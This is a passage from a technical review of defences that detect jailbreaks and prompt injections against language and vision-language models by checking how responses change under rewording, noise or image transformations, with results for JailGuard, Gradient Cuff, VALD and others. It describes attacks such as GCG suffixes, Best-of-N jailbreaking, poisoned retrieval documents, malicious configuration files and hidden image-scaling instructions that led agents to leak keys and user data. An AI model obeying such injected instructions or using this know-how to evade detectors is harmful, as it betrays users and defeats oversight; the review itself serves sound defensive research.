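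They also found that GCG suffixes carry more meaning than they appear to. When Vicuna paraphrased prompts with these suffixes, it often turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, such as "answer humorously" or "answer in the form of a computer program". Human evaluators saw two such paraphrases of the same harmful request and picked the one whose original prompt they thought had produced a given response. They were right 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A paraphrase can therefore preserve part of a suffix's meaning even when every character changes. Paraphrasing still cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna to 12%, so the exact tokens matter too.

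The disrupt-and-rectify method of Lin and colleagues combines both approaches. It randomly changes characters and words in copies of the prompt, has a language model rewrite the damaged text, and then takes a vote. If the model answers most of the copies, the user gets its answer to the original prompt. Otherwise, the user gets a refusal. The table gives the attack success rates from their tests on a small Vicuna model. In the adaptive version of the attack, PAIR rewords its prompts against the defended model.

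| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Adaptive PAIR | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 28% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |

AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines many persuasion and role-play strategies, succeeded at least 38% of the time against each of the three defences. The differences between the defences against GCG are therefore weak evidence of how they handle such attacks. Adapting PAIR to the defence raised the attack's success rate by only 2 to 8 points, but the comparison included no other adaptive attack. The other models were small or old by 2026 standards: Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5.

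### Adding noise to embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Gaussian noise can be added to embeddings, as it can to pixels. RESTA, the defence by Hase and colleagues, makes ten copies of the prompt and adds noise to the embeddings of the user's text in each. The model predicts the next token of the response from each copy, and the most common prediction becomes the next token for all of them. After 20 tokens the voting stops, and the model continues from the original prompt and the opening chosen by the vote. This relies on the model's tendency to continue a refusal once it has begun one.

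RESTA has no judge and does not flag manipulated prompts, so it is only meant to make the answer safer. The table compares it with SmoothLLM on Vicuna. The win rate is how often another model preferred Vicuna's answers to ordinary requests over reference answers.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 84.1% | 61.5% | 47% |
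| SmoothLLM | 7% | 65.8% | 27.8% | 24% |
| RESTA, noise level 1.0 | 2% | 30.4% | 50.3% | 27.5% |

The answers remained much better than SmoothLLM's by the first measure, but followed instructions only slightly better. At a noise level of 0.4, the model followed 44.4% of the instructions, but the PAIR attack succeeded half the time.

When random character changes replaced the embedding noise, with voting still done on each token, GCG succeeded 44% of the time, so much of the benefit comes from the embedding noise. Hase and colleagues used a different type of noise against RandomSearch, which still succeeded 44% of the time on Vicuna. A defender would have to choose one type before knowing the attack. They took all their attack prompts from a public collection made without RESTA in mind, so the results do not cover an attacker who optimises a prompt to withstand the noise.

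## Comparing a language model's responses to reworded prompts

SmoothLLM's vote depends only on whether most altered copies of a prompt lead to a refusal. JailGuard compares the responses with one another, so one response that differs from the rest can be enough to flag the prompt. This difference matters most for prompt injection. When an injection fails, the model usually goes back to the user's task instead of refusing, so a detector that counts refusals does not detect the attack.

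### From responses to a divergence score

*JailGuard* makes N altered copies of a prompt, eight by default, and runs the model on each. It turns each response into a vector by averaging standard vectors for its words, which give similar numbers to words with similar uses. The similarity of responses i and j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors V:

Sᵢⱼ = (Vᵢ · Vⱼ) / (‖Vᵢ‖ × ‖Vⱼ‖)

Row i of this matrix contains the similarity of response i to every response, including itself. The detector divides each row by its total so that the resulting values, Qᵢ, add up to 1. For every pair of rows, it then calculates Dᵢⱼ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Qᵢ from Qⱼ, with the same formula VisionGuard uses for images.

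It flags the prompt if any Dᵢⱼ reaches the threshold, which is 0.02 for text. It also flags the prompt if every response contains a refusal phrase, since eight similar refusals would otherwise produce a divergence near zero.

Suppose the model answers two altered copies of a jailbreak and refuses the third, with these similarities:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 (answer) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
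| Response 2 (answer) | 0.95 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Response 3 (refusal) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Dividing the first row by its sum, 2.45, gives 0.408, 0.388 and 0.204. Dividing the third by its sum, 2, gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The divergence between the two answers is 0.001, but the divergence from the refusal to either answer is 0.216, more than ten times the threshold. For an ordinary question with similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90, the largest divergence is about 0.004.

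With eight copies, a majority vote would ignore one odd response, but that response still triggers the alarm if the other seven are identical and its similarity to them is below about 0.75.

Averaging word vectors discards word order. "The message is spam, not a genuine offer" and "The message is a genuine offer, not spam" contain the same words, so their similarity is exactly 1. An attack that only reverses a verdict could therefore go undetected even when the responses disagree.

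### What JailGuard detected

JailGuard's dataset contains 11,000 inputs covering 15 types of attack, 12 on text and three on images. The text portion has 2,000 jailbreaks, 2,000 prompt injections and 6,000 ordinary prompts. The dataset includes only attacks that had worked on the target model, which for text was a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5.

Eight of the 18 transformations apply to text. They include inserting punctuation, substituting synonyms, and translating the prompt into a random language and back. "Targeted" insertion adds a mask marker after each character with a probability of 0.5%, or 2.5% in the three sentences with the most frequently repeated words. Jailbreaks that set up a role-play tend to repeat names and rules, so these sentences often contain the core of the attack.

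The default setting picks each copy's transformation at random, with a 52% chance of targeted insertion and a 24% chance each of punctuation and translation. The table compares this setting with single transformations and two other defences. The false positive rates are derived from the precision that *JailGuard* reports for each method.

| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
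|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 45.0% | 6.1% | 74.3% |
| Asking a language model to judge the prompt | 87.8% | 37.6% | 72.6% |
| JailGuard, punctuation | 65.7% | 8.1% | 81.4% |
| JailGuard, synonyms | 79.3% | 27.5% | 75.2% |
| JailGuard, translation | 83.4% | 20.7% | 80.9% |
| JailGuard, targeted insertion | 79.2% | 11.6% | 84.7% |
| JailGuard, default mixture | 86.1% | 13.8% | 86.14% |

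A detector that never flagged anything would be 60% accurate here, because 60% of the prompts are ordinary. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because the developers chose the mixture and the threshold using 70% of the data, then measured performance on all of it.

Most of JailGuard's improvement over SmoothLLM comes from comparing responses. When the developers kept JailGuard's altered prompts but detected attacks by a vote on refusal phrases instead, the detection rate fell from 86.1% to 41.8%.

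Detection varied with the type of attack. The default mixture caught more than 70% of the examples for ten of the 12 types of text attack, though one of the 12, DeepInception, had only two working examples, so its rate means little. The best setting for each of all 15 attack types caught between 77% and 100% of examples, but a defender would not know in advance which setting to use. Character changes did poorly against long role-play templates, where changing a few characters rarely affects an important part. Translation caught about 90% of handwritten templates, and synonyms caught 97% of attacks from TAP, which has a language model refine a request until it works, but both methods also raised far more false alarms.

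The detector missed some attacks that read like harmless questions. In one, a user posing as a story writer asked how a character could carry valuables across a border unnoticed. Both the model and the detector treated it as an ordinary request.

The developers tried one adaptive attack. It added harmless text full of repeated words to mislead targeted insertion and its counterpart, targeted replacement. Detection fell from 90% to 84% with targeted replacement and from 84% to 82.5% with targeted insertion. This attack only influences which sentences the detector alters most. A more direct attacker would look for a jailbreak that gets the same response from every altered copy.

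### How the number of copies matters

Reducing the number of copies, N, from eight to four halves the number of model calls. *JailGuard* reports that this lowers accuracy only slightly and leaves it above SmoothLLM's best result, and recommends four to six copies when computation is limited.

Adding copies has diminishing value because the detector reacts to the most unusual pair of responses, and ordinary prompts also occasionally produce an odd one. Suppose the model refuses one in five altered copies of a jailbreak and gives an odd answer to one in 50 copies of an ordinary question. If one odd response is enough to raise the alarm, the rates are:

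| Copies | Jailbreak flagged | Ordinary question flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 8% |
| 8 | 83% | 15% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 48% |

JailGuard's measurements followed this pattern. On a sample of 1,000 text prompts, the default mixture's detection rate rose from 66% with two copies to 100% with 32, but accuracy for most transformations peaked between six and 14 copies and then declined.

### How quickly the chance of refusal changes

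Two prompts can get the same answer even if the model almost refused one of them. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, built a detector that estimates the probability of a refusal and how quickly it changes near the prompt. They define the "refusal loss" of a prompt x as

φ(x) = 1 − (probability that the model refuses x)

The detector generates ten responses and estimates φ as f(x), the share without a refusal phrase. If f(x) is below 0.5, most of the responses are refusals, and the detector rejects the prompt.

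Otherwise, it generates ten random vectors u₁, …, u₁₀. For each one, it adds μuᵢ, with μ = 0.02, to the embedding of every token in the prompt and estimates the refusal loss again. It combines the changes into an approximate gradient:

g(x) = (1/10) × Σᵢ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] × uᵢ

The detector rejects the prompt if the length of g exceeds a threshold chosen from ordinary prompts. (Hu and colleagues print the formula without the factor of 1/10, but their reported values imply it.)

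The two models in the experiments, Llama 2 and Vicuna, use embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so the ten random vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. The length of g is therefore about 1,012 times the typical (root-mean-square) change in f. Llama 2's threshold of 429 corresponds to a typical change of 42 percentage points in the refusal rate, and Vicuna's threshold of 131 to only 13 points. The median length of g for GCG prompts on Llama 2 was 1,013, which is the maximum and occurs when all ten nudges switch the model completely between refusing and complying.

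Some of this signal may be random variation. If the model refuses a prompt 10% of the time with or without a nudge, two estimates of that rate, each from ten responses, will typically differ by about 13 points by chance. That is enough to reach Vicuna's threshold, so the detector can flag a prompt just because the model sometimes refuses it and sometimes answers.

Across six types of jailbreak, the full detector stopped an average of 88.3% of attacks on Llama 2 and 74.3% on Vicuna, with false positive rates of 2.2% and 3.4%. The first step alone stopped 69.8% for Llama 2 and 29.6% for Vicuna. All these figures include prompts that the model would have refused without the detector. The detector requires up to 110 responses for every prompt.

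Hu and colleagues also adapted three attacks to their detector. One was a version of GCG that optimised its suffix to work with and without noise in the embeddings. It lowered the median gradient length on Vicuna from 876 to 636, still far above the threshold, and detection barely changed. But when the rewording attack PAIR was run against the defended model, the share of its attacks that the detector stopped on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. Rewording in ordinary language often produced a stable attack, which was harder to find by searching for exact tokens.

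### Masking words and watching the logits

The refusal rate says little about prompt injections. Lin, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *UniGuardian*, use the model's logits instead. UniGuardian first lets the model write a response of k tokens. It then masks a few random words in each of many copies of the prompt, gives the model each masked copy followed by the same response, and records how strongly the model still supports that response. The score for copy i is

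Sᵢ = (1/k) × Σⱼ (σ(Lᵢⱼ) − σ(Lⱼ))²

Here Lⱼ is the logit for the response's jth token with the full prompt, Lᵢⱼ is the same token's logit with the ith masked copy, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. From each copy's score, UniGuardian subtracts the average score of all the copies, then divides by their standard deviation. It uses the largest result as the prompt's suspicion score, which is therefore high when a few masks affect the logits far more than the others do.

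For a prompt of 100 words, the method makes 200 copies with about four words masked in each. If the attack depends on one word, about eight copies will mask it. If only the responses to those eight change, and all by the same amount, the suspicion score is √(192/8), or about 4.9. If the attack depends on ten words and masking any of them disables it, the responses to about 70 copies change and the score falls to 1.4. An attack that is very easy to disable can therefore get a low score if it depends on many words.

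Lin, Lao and colleagues justify the method with a proposition about the model's loss, which measures how unlikely the attacker's target response is. Under their conditions, masking part of the attack raises this loss by more than masking the same number of other words. One condition is that the attack's words affect the logits more than other words do, so the proposition cannot show that real attacks behave this way.

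The results below cover models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters and count only successful attacks.

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A word or phrase that the attacker trained the model to obey | 0.94–1.00 |
| Injected instructions and jailbreaks, five datasets | 0.75–0.90 |
| A misleading tag added to a text the model has to classify | 0.75–0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 0.96–0.99 |
| Harmful requests reworded by a trained attack model | 0.67 |

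The first and last rows fit the explanation above. A trained trigger, known as a backdoor, is concentrated in a few words, while a reworded request has no separate part to mask. Asking a language model whether to allow the reworded requests worked better, with an AUROC of 0.81.

The results on human-written jailbreaks are harder to explain, because these prompts are readable and the attack is often spread over many sentences. Length may partly explain the results. UniGuardian makes two masked copies for every word, so a longer prompt produces more scores, and the largest score tends to rise with the number of scores. Even if the standardised scores were random and normally distributed, the largest would average about 2.7 with 200 copies and 3.5 with 2,500. A comparison with ordinary prompts of the same length would show how much of the result reflects the attack itself.

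### Attacks written in ordinary language

Rewording a prompt reveals an attack only to the extent that the attack depends on its particular wording. A paraphrase is supposed to keep a prompt's meaning, so if a model's response depended only on meaning, a perfect paraphrase would never change it, whether the prompt was a recipe request or a jailbreak. Comparing responses could not then distinguish attacks from ordinary prompts.

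Real models respond to wording as well as meaning, so paraphrasing disables some readable jailbreaks, as the earlier results on persuasion showed. Real paraphrases also change meaning. In one example from *JailGuard*, translating a prompt into another language and back turned the name of a role-play character into several different ordinary words and reversed a negation. Translation may therefore succeed against handwritten templates partly because it damages their content. Such damage would also help explain why translation disturbs so many ordinary prompts.

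Some prompt injections depend even less on wording, because they get their authority from where they appear. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that review code submitted to projects on GitHub. Many of these agents read a configuration file with instructions from the project's owners. An outsider can include such a file in a proposed change, and the agent may load it as trusted guidance before starting its review. Agents from all four AI providers in the study were vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

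Isbarov and colleagues ran each of 11 attack scenarios five times, and on GitHub the outcome was the same every time. The runs did not vary the wording, so they show stability only under repetition. But a reworded file would still be in the same trusted place, so there is little reason to expect a paraphrase to disable the attack. The researchers describe the most serious weaknesses as structural, but note that leading models increasingly resist instructions placed in the description of a proposed change, which the agent treats as less trustworthy.

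An attack can also combine a fragile part with a stable one. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, studied assistants that search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to a language model. Across 11 standard collections, the search never returned a document containing only malicious instructions in response to natural queries. Adding a short string of tokens, optimised to make the document look relevant to a particular query, brought the retrieval rate close to 100%. In one test, a single poisoned email led GPT-4o to send out private login keys more than 80% of the time.

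The optimised string helps get the document retrieved, which happens before the language model reads it. A detector that masks or rewords the retrieved text could destroy the string but leave the instructions intact, so the model would respond as before. To exploit the string's fragility, the defender would have to alter documents before the search and check whether they still rank highly. Even at that stage, the string may not be fragile. Chang and colleagues found that the defences they tested did not adequately prevent malicious text from being retrieved, and that adapted versions of their attack reliably got past them.

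### Random alterations that help the attacker

Random changes can also turn a refusal into a harmful answer. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) repeatedly altered harmful requests by shuffling letters, changing capitalisation and adding character noise, until the model complied or they reached 10,000 attempts. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both leading models in 2024. With 100 attempts per request, the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41%. Sending each unaltered request once worked 0.6% of the time.

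Repetition explains only part of this success. On three models, 500 altered attempts per request succeeded on 24–68% of requests, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for sending the original request 500 times.

When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts to the model again, the prompts worked only about 30% of the time on average, ranging from 15% to 46% by model. These tests used the usual randomness in how a model chooses its words. With that randomness set to its minimum, prompts tended to work either nearly every time or almost never.

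This favours a detector that compares responses. If each of eight altered copies has a 30% chance of producing a harmful answer, all eight will do so about once in 15,000 tries. But an attacker can try many times, and some prompts will work more reliably than average. At a 90% chance per copy, all eight would produce a harmful answer 43% of the time. Hughes and colleagues also combined random alterations with a long series of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. This cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274.

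A defence that answers from an altered copy of the prompt gives the attacker another chance with every alteration. A detector avoids this problem if it uses the model's responses to the copies only to decide whether to block the prompt.

How success grows with the number of attempts is disputed. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law,

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

where N is the number of attempts and a and b are constants fitted for each model. Using the first 1,000 attempts to predict the final success rates gave an average error of 4.6 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the success rate does not follow a clean power law, and that the limited size of the datasets could explain an apparent change to faster growth at large N.

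Requests clearly differ in difficulty, whatever the exact curve of success rate against number of attempts. If every attempt on every request had the same chance of success, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would imply almost certain success after 10,000, well above the 78% observed. A request the model nearly always refuses can take thousands of attempts, so a defender who notices repeated refusals could block the user long before an attempt succeeds.

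### Which text attacks the signal can reveal

Hu and colleagues tested three defences on the same six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the share of attacks stopped on Vicuna. The false positive rates were 3.4% for Gradient Cuff, zero for SmoothLLM and 5.8% for the perplexity filter.

| Attack | Gradient Cuff | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 89% | 56% | 100% |
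| AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts | 49% | 0% | 1% |
| PAIR | 69% | 25% | 24% |
| TAP | 57% | 43% | 18% |
| Requests encoded as strings of letters and digits | 100% | 91% | 43% |
| Requests translated into other languages | 81% | 34% | 54% |

The instability test is best suited to attacks that need an exact string, such as GCG suffixes and backdoor triggers. For GCG, however, the perplexity filter works even better and uses a fraction of the compute. The instability test is more useful for strings that look normal, such as a backdoor trigger made of everyday words.

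The signal should also reveal prompts that succeed by luck, including most Best-of-N successes. In these cases, the instability comes from variation in the model's own responses, so sending the same prompt several times may work nearly as well as altering it.

Role-play templates and prompts refined by a language model fall in between. Much of their effect comes from their meaning, but many still depend on particular names, phrases or framing. Detection rates for them vary with the model and the transformation.

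The signal will probably miss harmful requests that the model mistakes for innocent ones, and instructions that it follows because they appear in a trusted place. In both cases, the model responds to the altered prompt for the same reason it responded to the original. A defender would have to judge the content of the request, or restrict which files an agent accepts as instructions.

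## Testing images given to vision-language models

A vision-language model uses a vision encoder to turn a picture into embeddings, which its language model processes alongside the embeddings of the words. An attacker can therefore manipulate the picture as well as the text, and pixels are easier to optimise than words because their values can change by tiny amounts. Pictures also make testing easier for the defender, because slightly blurring or cropping a photograph changes its meaning less than swapping words changes the meaning of a sentence.

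### Three ways an image can carry an attack

An attacker can add optimised noise to an image, as in the panda picture, to make the model answer a harmful request or describe something that isn't there. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) shows a photograph of a dog with a frisbee that a model described as a red fire hydrant after such an attack. Blurring, compression or a slight crop should expose the attack, because these change the exact pixel values but leave the dog recognisable.

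An attacker can also put readable text or harmful content in the picture. One method moves the forbidden words of a request into the image, so that the typed prompt looks harmless. If a blur is light enough that a person can still read the words, the model usually can too. To expose this attack, the defender has to make the text harder for the model to read, for example by rotating, flipping or partly covering the image. But these changes also make harmless text harder to read, such as the text on a receipt or a road sign.

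The third kind of attack relies on the product shrinking large images before the model sees them. The attacker prepares a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows an instruction when shrunk. Comparing the picture before and after resizing should expose the attack.

### JailGuard's results on images

*JailGuard* makes eight altered copies of an image and applies its divergence test to the model's responses, with a threshold of 0.025. The test set contained 600 ordinary images and 400 attacks that had worked on MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model. Half of the attacks used optimised noise, and the other half showed the sensitive words of a harmful request as text, either on a blank background or in a generated picture.

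By default, each copy receives Gaussian blur (45% of the time), rotation by up to 180 degrees (34%) or posterisation (21%), which reduces bit depth. With this mixture, the method detected 88.25% of the attacks, with an overall accuracy of 82.90%. The reported precision of 74% implies that it also flagged about 21% of the ordinary images. Asking the model whether an input was harmful detected only 34% of the attacks, but flagged only about 5% of the ordinary images. As with text, the developers chose the mixture and threshold using 70% of the same data.

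The ten transformations, used one at a time, gave similar results. Detection rates ranged from 72.5% for cropping to 80% for vertical flips, and false positive rates from about 16% to 23%. Turning images grey detected 77% of the attacks, even though it should leave an image's text and much of its noise intact. Some of the signal may therefore come from random variation in MiniGPT-4's answers. Running the model eight times on the unaltered image would show how much.

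### Denoising the picture or drawing it again

JailGuard has to generate a full response to every copy. CIDER, the detector in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), avoids this by comparing embeddings. It measures how similar the image is to the user's text, removes noise from the image and measures again. If the similarity changes too much, CIDER flags the input. The idea is that optimised noise can give a picture a harmful meaning that brings it closer to a harmful request, and denoising removes that meaning.

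Denoising does not erase clearly printed words, so the test works better on optimised noise than on readable content. The CIDER paper lists jailbreaks made without optimisation as future work and reports that the defence impaired the model's performance on normal tasks.

*MirrorCheck* (2024) uses a more drastic transformation. The model describes the picture, an image generator draws a new picture from the description, and the detector compares the two. In the fire hydrant example, the original shows a dog, but the new picture would show a hydrant. None of the original pixels are copied into the new picture, so the noise can affect it only through the description. The test works only if the attack changes the description, so a jailbreak image could pass if the model describes it correctly but still answers a harmful request.

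### A cheap check before an expensive one

VALD, the system by Kadvil and colleagues, defends against attacks that make a model describe a picture wrongly. Its first stage generates no text. It makes ten altered copies of the image, using large crops, masked pixels, blur and JPEG compression, and runs them through the vision encoder with the original. If z(x) is the embedding of image x and sim is cosine similarity, the image passes when

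(1/10) × Σₖ sim(z(x), z(Tₖ(x))) ≥ τ

Kadvil and colleagues set the threshold τ so that 95% of a sample of ordinary images pass. The model then answers from the original picture. The check increases the time to write a caption from 1.8 to 1.9 seconds.

If an image fails, the model describes the original and all ten copies, and VALD applies JailGuard's divergence test to the descriptions. This clears another 0.5–1% of ordinary images. For images that are not cleared, a larger language model uses only the descriptions to write a new one from the details that most of them share. A false alarm therefore adds about 21 seconds but does not block the user.

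The table shows results on 1,000 photographs for three small models. Two of the attacks, MF-ii and MixAttack, use the weights of the vision encoder. The third, M-Attack, targets models whose weights the attacker can't see and includes crops in its optimisation.

| Model | Ordinary images flagged | MF-ii detected | MixAttack detected | M-Attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
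| MiniGPT-v2 | 4.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0% | 98.7% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

The attacks that VALD missed did little damage. When Kadvil and colleagues ran the full procedure on every attacked image, the captions were barely better than when they ran it only on the images VALD had flagged.

Even a 4% false positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If 5% of the images are attacks, only about 57% of the images that VALD flags on LLaVA are attacks. At that attack rate, VALD takes an average of 3.8 seconds per image, compared with 52.7 seconds for SmoothVLM, an earlier defence that runs the model on altered copies of every image. The threshold also depends on the type of picture, and when it was set on one photograph collection, VALD flagged more ordinary images from another.

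VALD relies on the model making different mistakes on different copies of an image. Kadvil and colleagues describe a failure on a noisy picture of two motorcycles. The model reported a third motorcycle in most of the altered copies, so the final caption described three. If the same error appears in every copy, the descriptions agree and VALD treats the error as correct.

Against M-Attack, adding copies improved the captions up to ten copies, but the captions were worse with twelve. Kadvil and colleagues suggest this happens because an error repeated often enough no longer looks like an outlier. They did not test an attack that tries to keep the image's embedding stable under all of VALD's transformations.

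### How much the transformation matters

VALD mixes transformations because any one of them can fail completely. Kadvil and colleagues scored LLaVA's captions by their similarity to human ones, and captions of unattacked photographs averaged 0.722. M-Attack reduced this to 0.360. Using only crops left the score at 0.359, while using only blur restored it to 0.707. Crops worked well against MF-ii, raising the score from 0.268 to 0.716. M-Attack is designed to withstand crops, and other attacks go further by optimising images to survive screenshots.

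The best strength also varied by transformation. Crops and masks generally produced the best captions when most of the picture remained, at 95% of the width and height or with 10% of the pixels masked. Blur and JPEG compression worked better when stronger. Compressing at quality 30 raised the M-Attack score to 0.701, compared with 0.653 at quality 50.

Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, measured how often two kinds of optimised jailbreak image still worked after common transformations. They tested Qwen-VL on the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. The table gives attack success rates.

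| Transformation | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 92% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 5% | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% | 6% |
| Blur, 3 × 3 pixels | 8% | 9% |
| Shrink to 90% and restore | 7% | 10% |
| Crop to 90% and restore size | 9% | 7% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 66% | 91% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.02 | 67% | 91% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.05 | 5% | 19% |
| Brightness and contrast up 10% | 6% | 85% |
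| Brightness and contrast down 10% | 6% | 16% |

Very light compression stopped nearly all the new attacks. At least 86 of the 100 requests must have gone from success to failure, which would give a detector a strong signal. Noise of 0.01 or 0.02 may have changed no more than one outcome, so a detector using it could have missed almost every attack.

Part of the reason is probably the size of the noise. By default, the new attack can change each pixel value by up to 0.063, and random noise has to be much larger than a deliberately chosen change to have the same effect. Unlike random noise, compression and resizing alter fine detail systematically. The brightness results are harder to explain. A 10% increase left the new attack almost intact, a 10% decrease stopped most of it, and either change defeated the earlier attack.

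These results come from one model, and the new attack uses the same image for every request, so another image might behave differently. Li and colleagues also did not measure how ordinary images respond, which a defender would need to know to set a threshold. But a service that recompressed every upload would stop most of these attacks without needing to detect them.

### Comparison with detectors that read the model's internal activity

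Most results so far come from each detector's own developers. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared several detectors on the same 400 ordinary inputs and six kinds of jailbreak. Two of the jailbreaks use optimised noise. The other four manipulate the request or the picture in other ways, for example by drawing the request as a flowchart.

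JailGuard, CIDER and MirrorCheck use only the model's inputs and outputs. GradSafe uses gradients. HiddenDetect uses activity inside the network, as does Learning to Detect, Liang and colleagues' own detector. The table gives the average AUROC over the six attacks.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 15–21 |
| CIDER | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.8–1.4 |
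| MirrorCheck | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.0–3.1 |
| GradSafe | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.9–1.1 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Learning to Detect | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.3–0.6 |

The three input–output detectors did little better than chance. With the false positive rate fixed at 1%, they often detected no attacks at all.

Readable attacks cannot fully explain this, because the detectors also did poorly against optimised noise. On LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, JailGuard's AUROC against the two noise attacks was between 0.42 and 0.49, though it reached 0.70 and 0.80 on CogVLM. CIDER's ranged from 0.15 to 0.72. A score of 0.15 means the attacks usually changed less than the ordinary inputs did. Some attacks on CLIP, an image–text model, are also unusually stable.

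CIDER did best on requests drawn as flowcharts, with an AUROC of 0.94 on Qwen2.5-VL. The reasoning behind CIDER applies least to these images because they contain no optimised noise. Flowcharts look very different from most photographs, so CIDER may have detected the style of the image rather than an attack.

The test data may explain part of JailGuard's poor results. Its developers kept only successful attacks, whereas Liang and colleagues describe no such filter. If the model refuses a failed attack every time, its responses hardly differ. The ordinary inputs came from a benchmark of demanding questions, whose answers may vary more than simple captions.

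The same team reports much better results for JailGuard in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). On the five attacks that both papers cover, JailGuard's average AUROC on LLaVA is 0.73 in that paper and 0.48 in the comparison above. Because the two results differ so much, neither reliably indicates how JailGuard would perform in a product.

Learning to Detect works on the untransformed input. At each layer of the model, a simple classifier estimates the probability that the model represents the input as unsafe. Liang and colleagues trained these classifiers on 100 pairs of ordinary and openly harmful requests, without any jailbreaks. They then trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the layer-by-layer pattern of safe inputs. The detector flags a new input if this network reconstructs its pattern badly.

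The method works because a jailbreak can change the model's answer and still leave signs of a harmful request in the middle layers. It is fast because it needs only one pass through the model. But the defender must be able to read the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't allow. Liang and colleagues did not test attacks designed to hide these signs, and they acknowledge that such attacks might succeed.

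### Stability as one signal among several

A detector can also measure stability inside the model and combine it with other evidence. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes such a detector for classifiers based on models like CLIP. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a ship lies close to the words "a photo of a ship". Many chat models use a CLIP encoder to process images.

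The detector compares an image with 70 general descriptions in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. It condenses the similarities into 43 numbers, and a small neural network trained on ordinary and attacked images uses them to decide whether the image has been attacked. Only two of the numbers measure stability under transformation. They show how much the image's embedding and its similarities to the descriptions change, on average, after slight shifts, blurring or contrast adjustments.

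In a test with PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, a detector using the 30 numbers that summarise the categories caught 74% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Adding the two stability numbers raised this to 88%, a larger gain than any other group of features gave, and using all 43 numbers raised it to 93%. The stability measurements also take the most time, because they require three more passes through the image encoder, which raises the time per image from about 13 to 29 milliseconds.

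The detector also worked on unfamiliar attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained it only on PGD, its AUROC against four other attacks was at least 0.90 on three datasets. Attacks that took the detector into account reduced its average AUROC to 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, another set of small photographs. In the same test, four detectors that measure an image's position among other embeddings had average AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.75.

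The detector is therefore still somewhat useful against an attacker who knows about it, but much less than against attacks that ignored it, where it scored 0.97 to nearly 1 on those datasets. The experiments also covered only classification. A jailbreak image that leaves the apparent subject of the picture unchanged may have less effect on the picture's similarity to words for animals and vehicles.

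### Content that appears only after resizing

An image-scaling attack exploits the program that prepares the picture, not the model. If a product shrinks a picture from 4,000 × 4,000 pixels to 1,000 × 1,000 by keeping one pixel from every 4 × 4 block, an attacker can control the entire image the model receives by changing only the pixels that are kept, one in 16. A person viewing the picture at full size mostly sees the other 15. Scaling methods that blend neighbouring pixels give the attacker less freedom, but can still give some pixels much more weight than others.

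In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security firm Trail of Bits attacked deployed products with large pictures whose hidden instructions became readable only after the product shrank the pictures. In Google's Gemini command-line tool, this prompt injection led the assistant to send the user's data to the attacker. The attack also worked on the Gemini web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark. SecurityWeek notes that users of a command-line tool may never see the smaller picture, so they have little chance of noticing the attack.

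Decamouflage, a detector introduced in 2020 for image classifiers, shrinks an image, enlarges it to its original size and compares the result with the original, for example by calculating the average squared change in pixel value. An ordinary photograph loses some sharpness but otherwise looks the same, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Shrinking a manipulated picture replaces the visible content with the hidden content.

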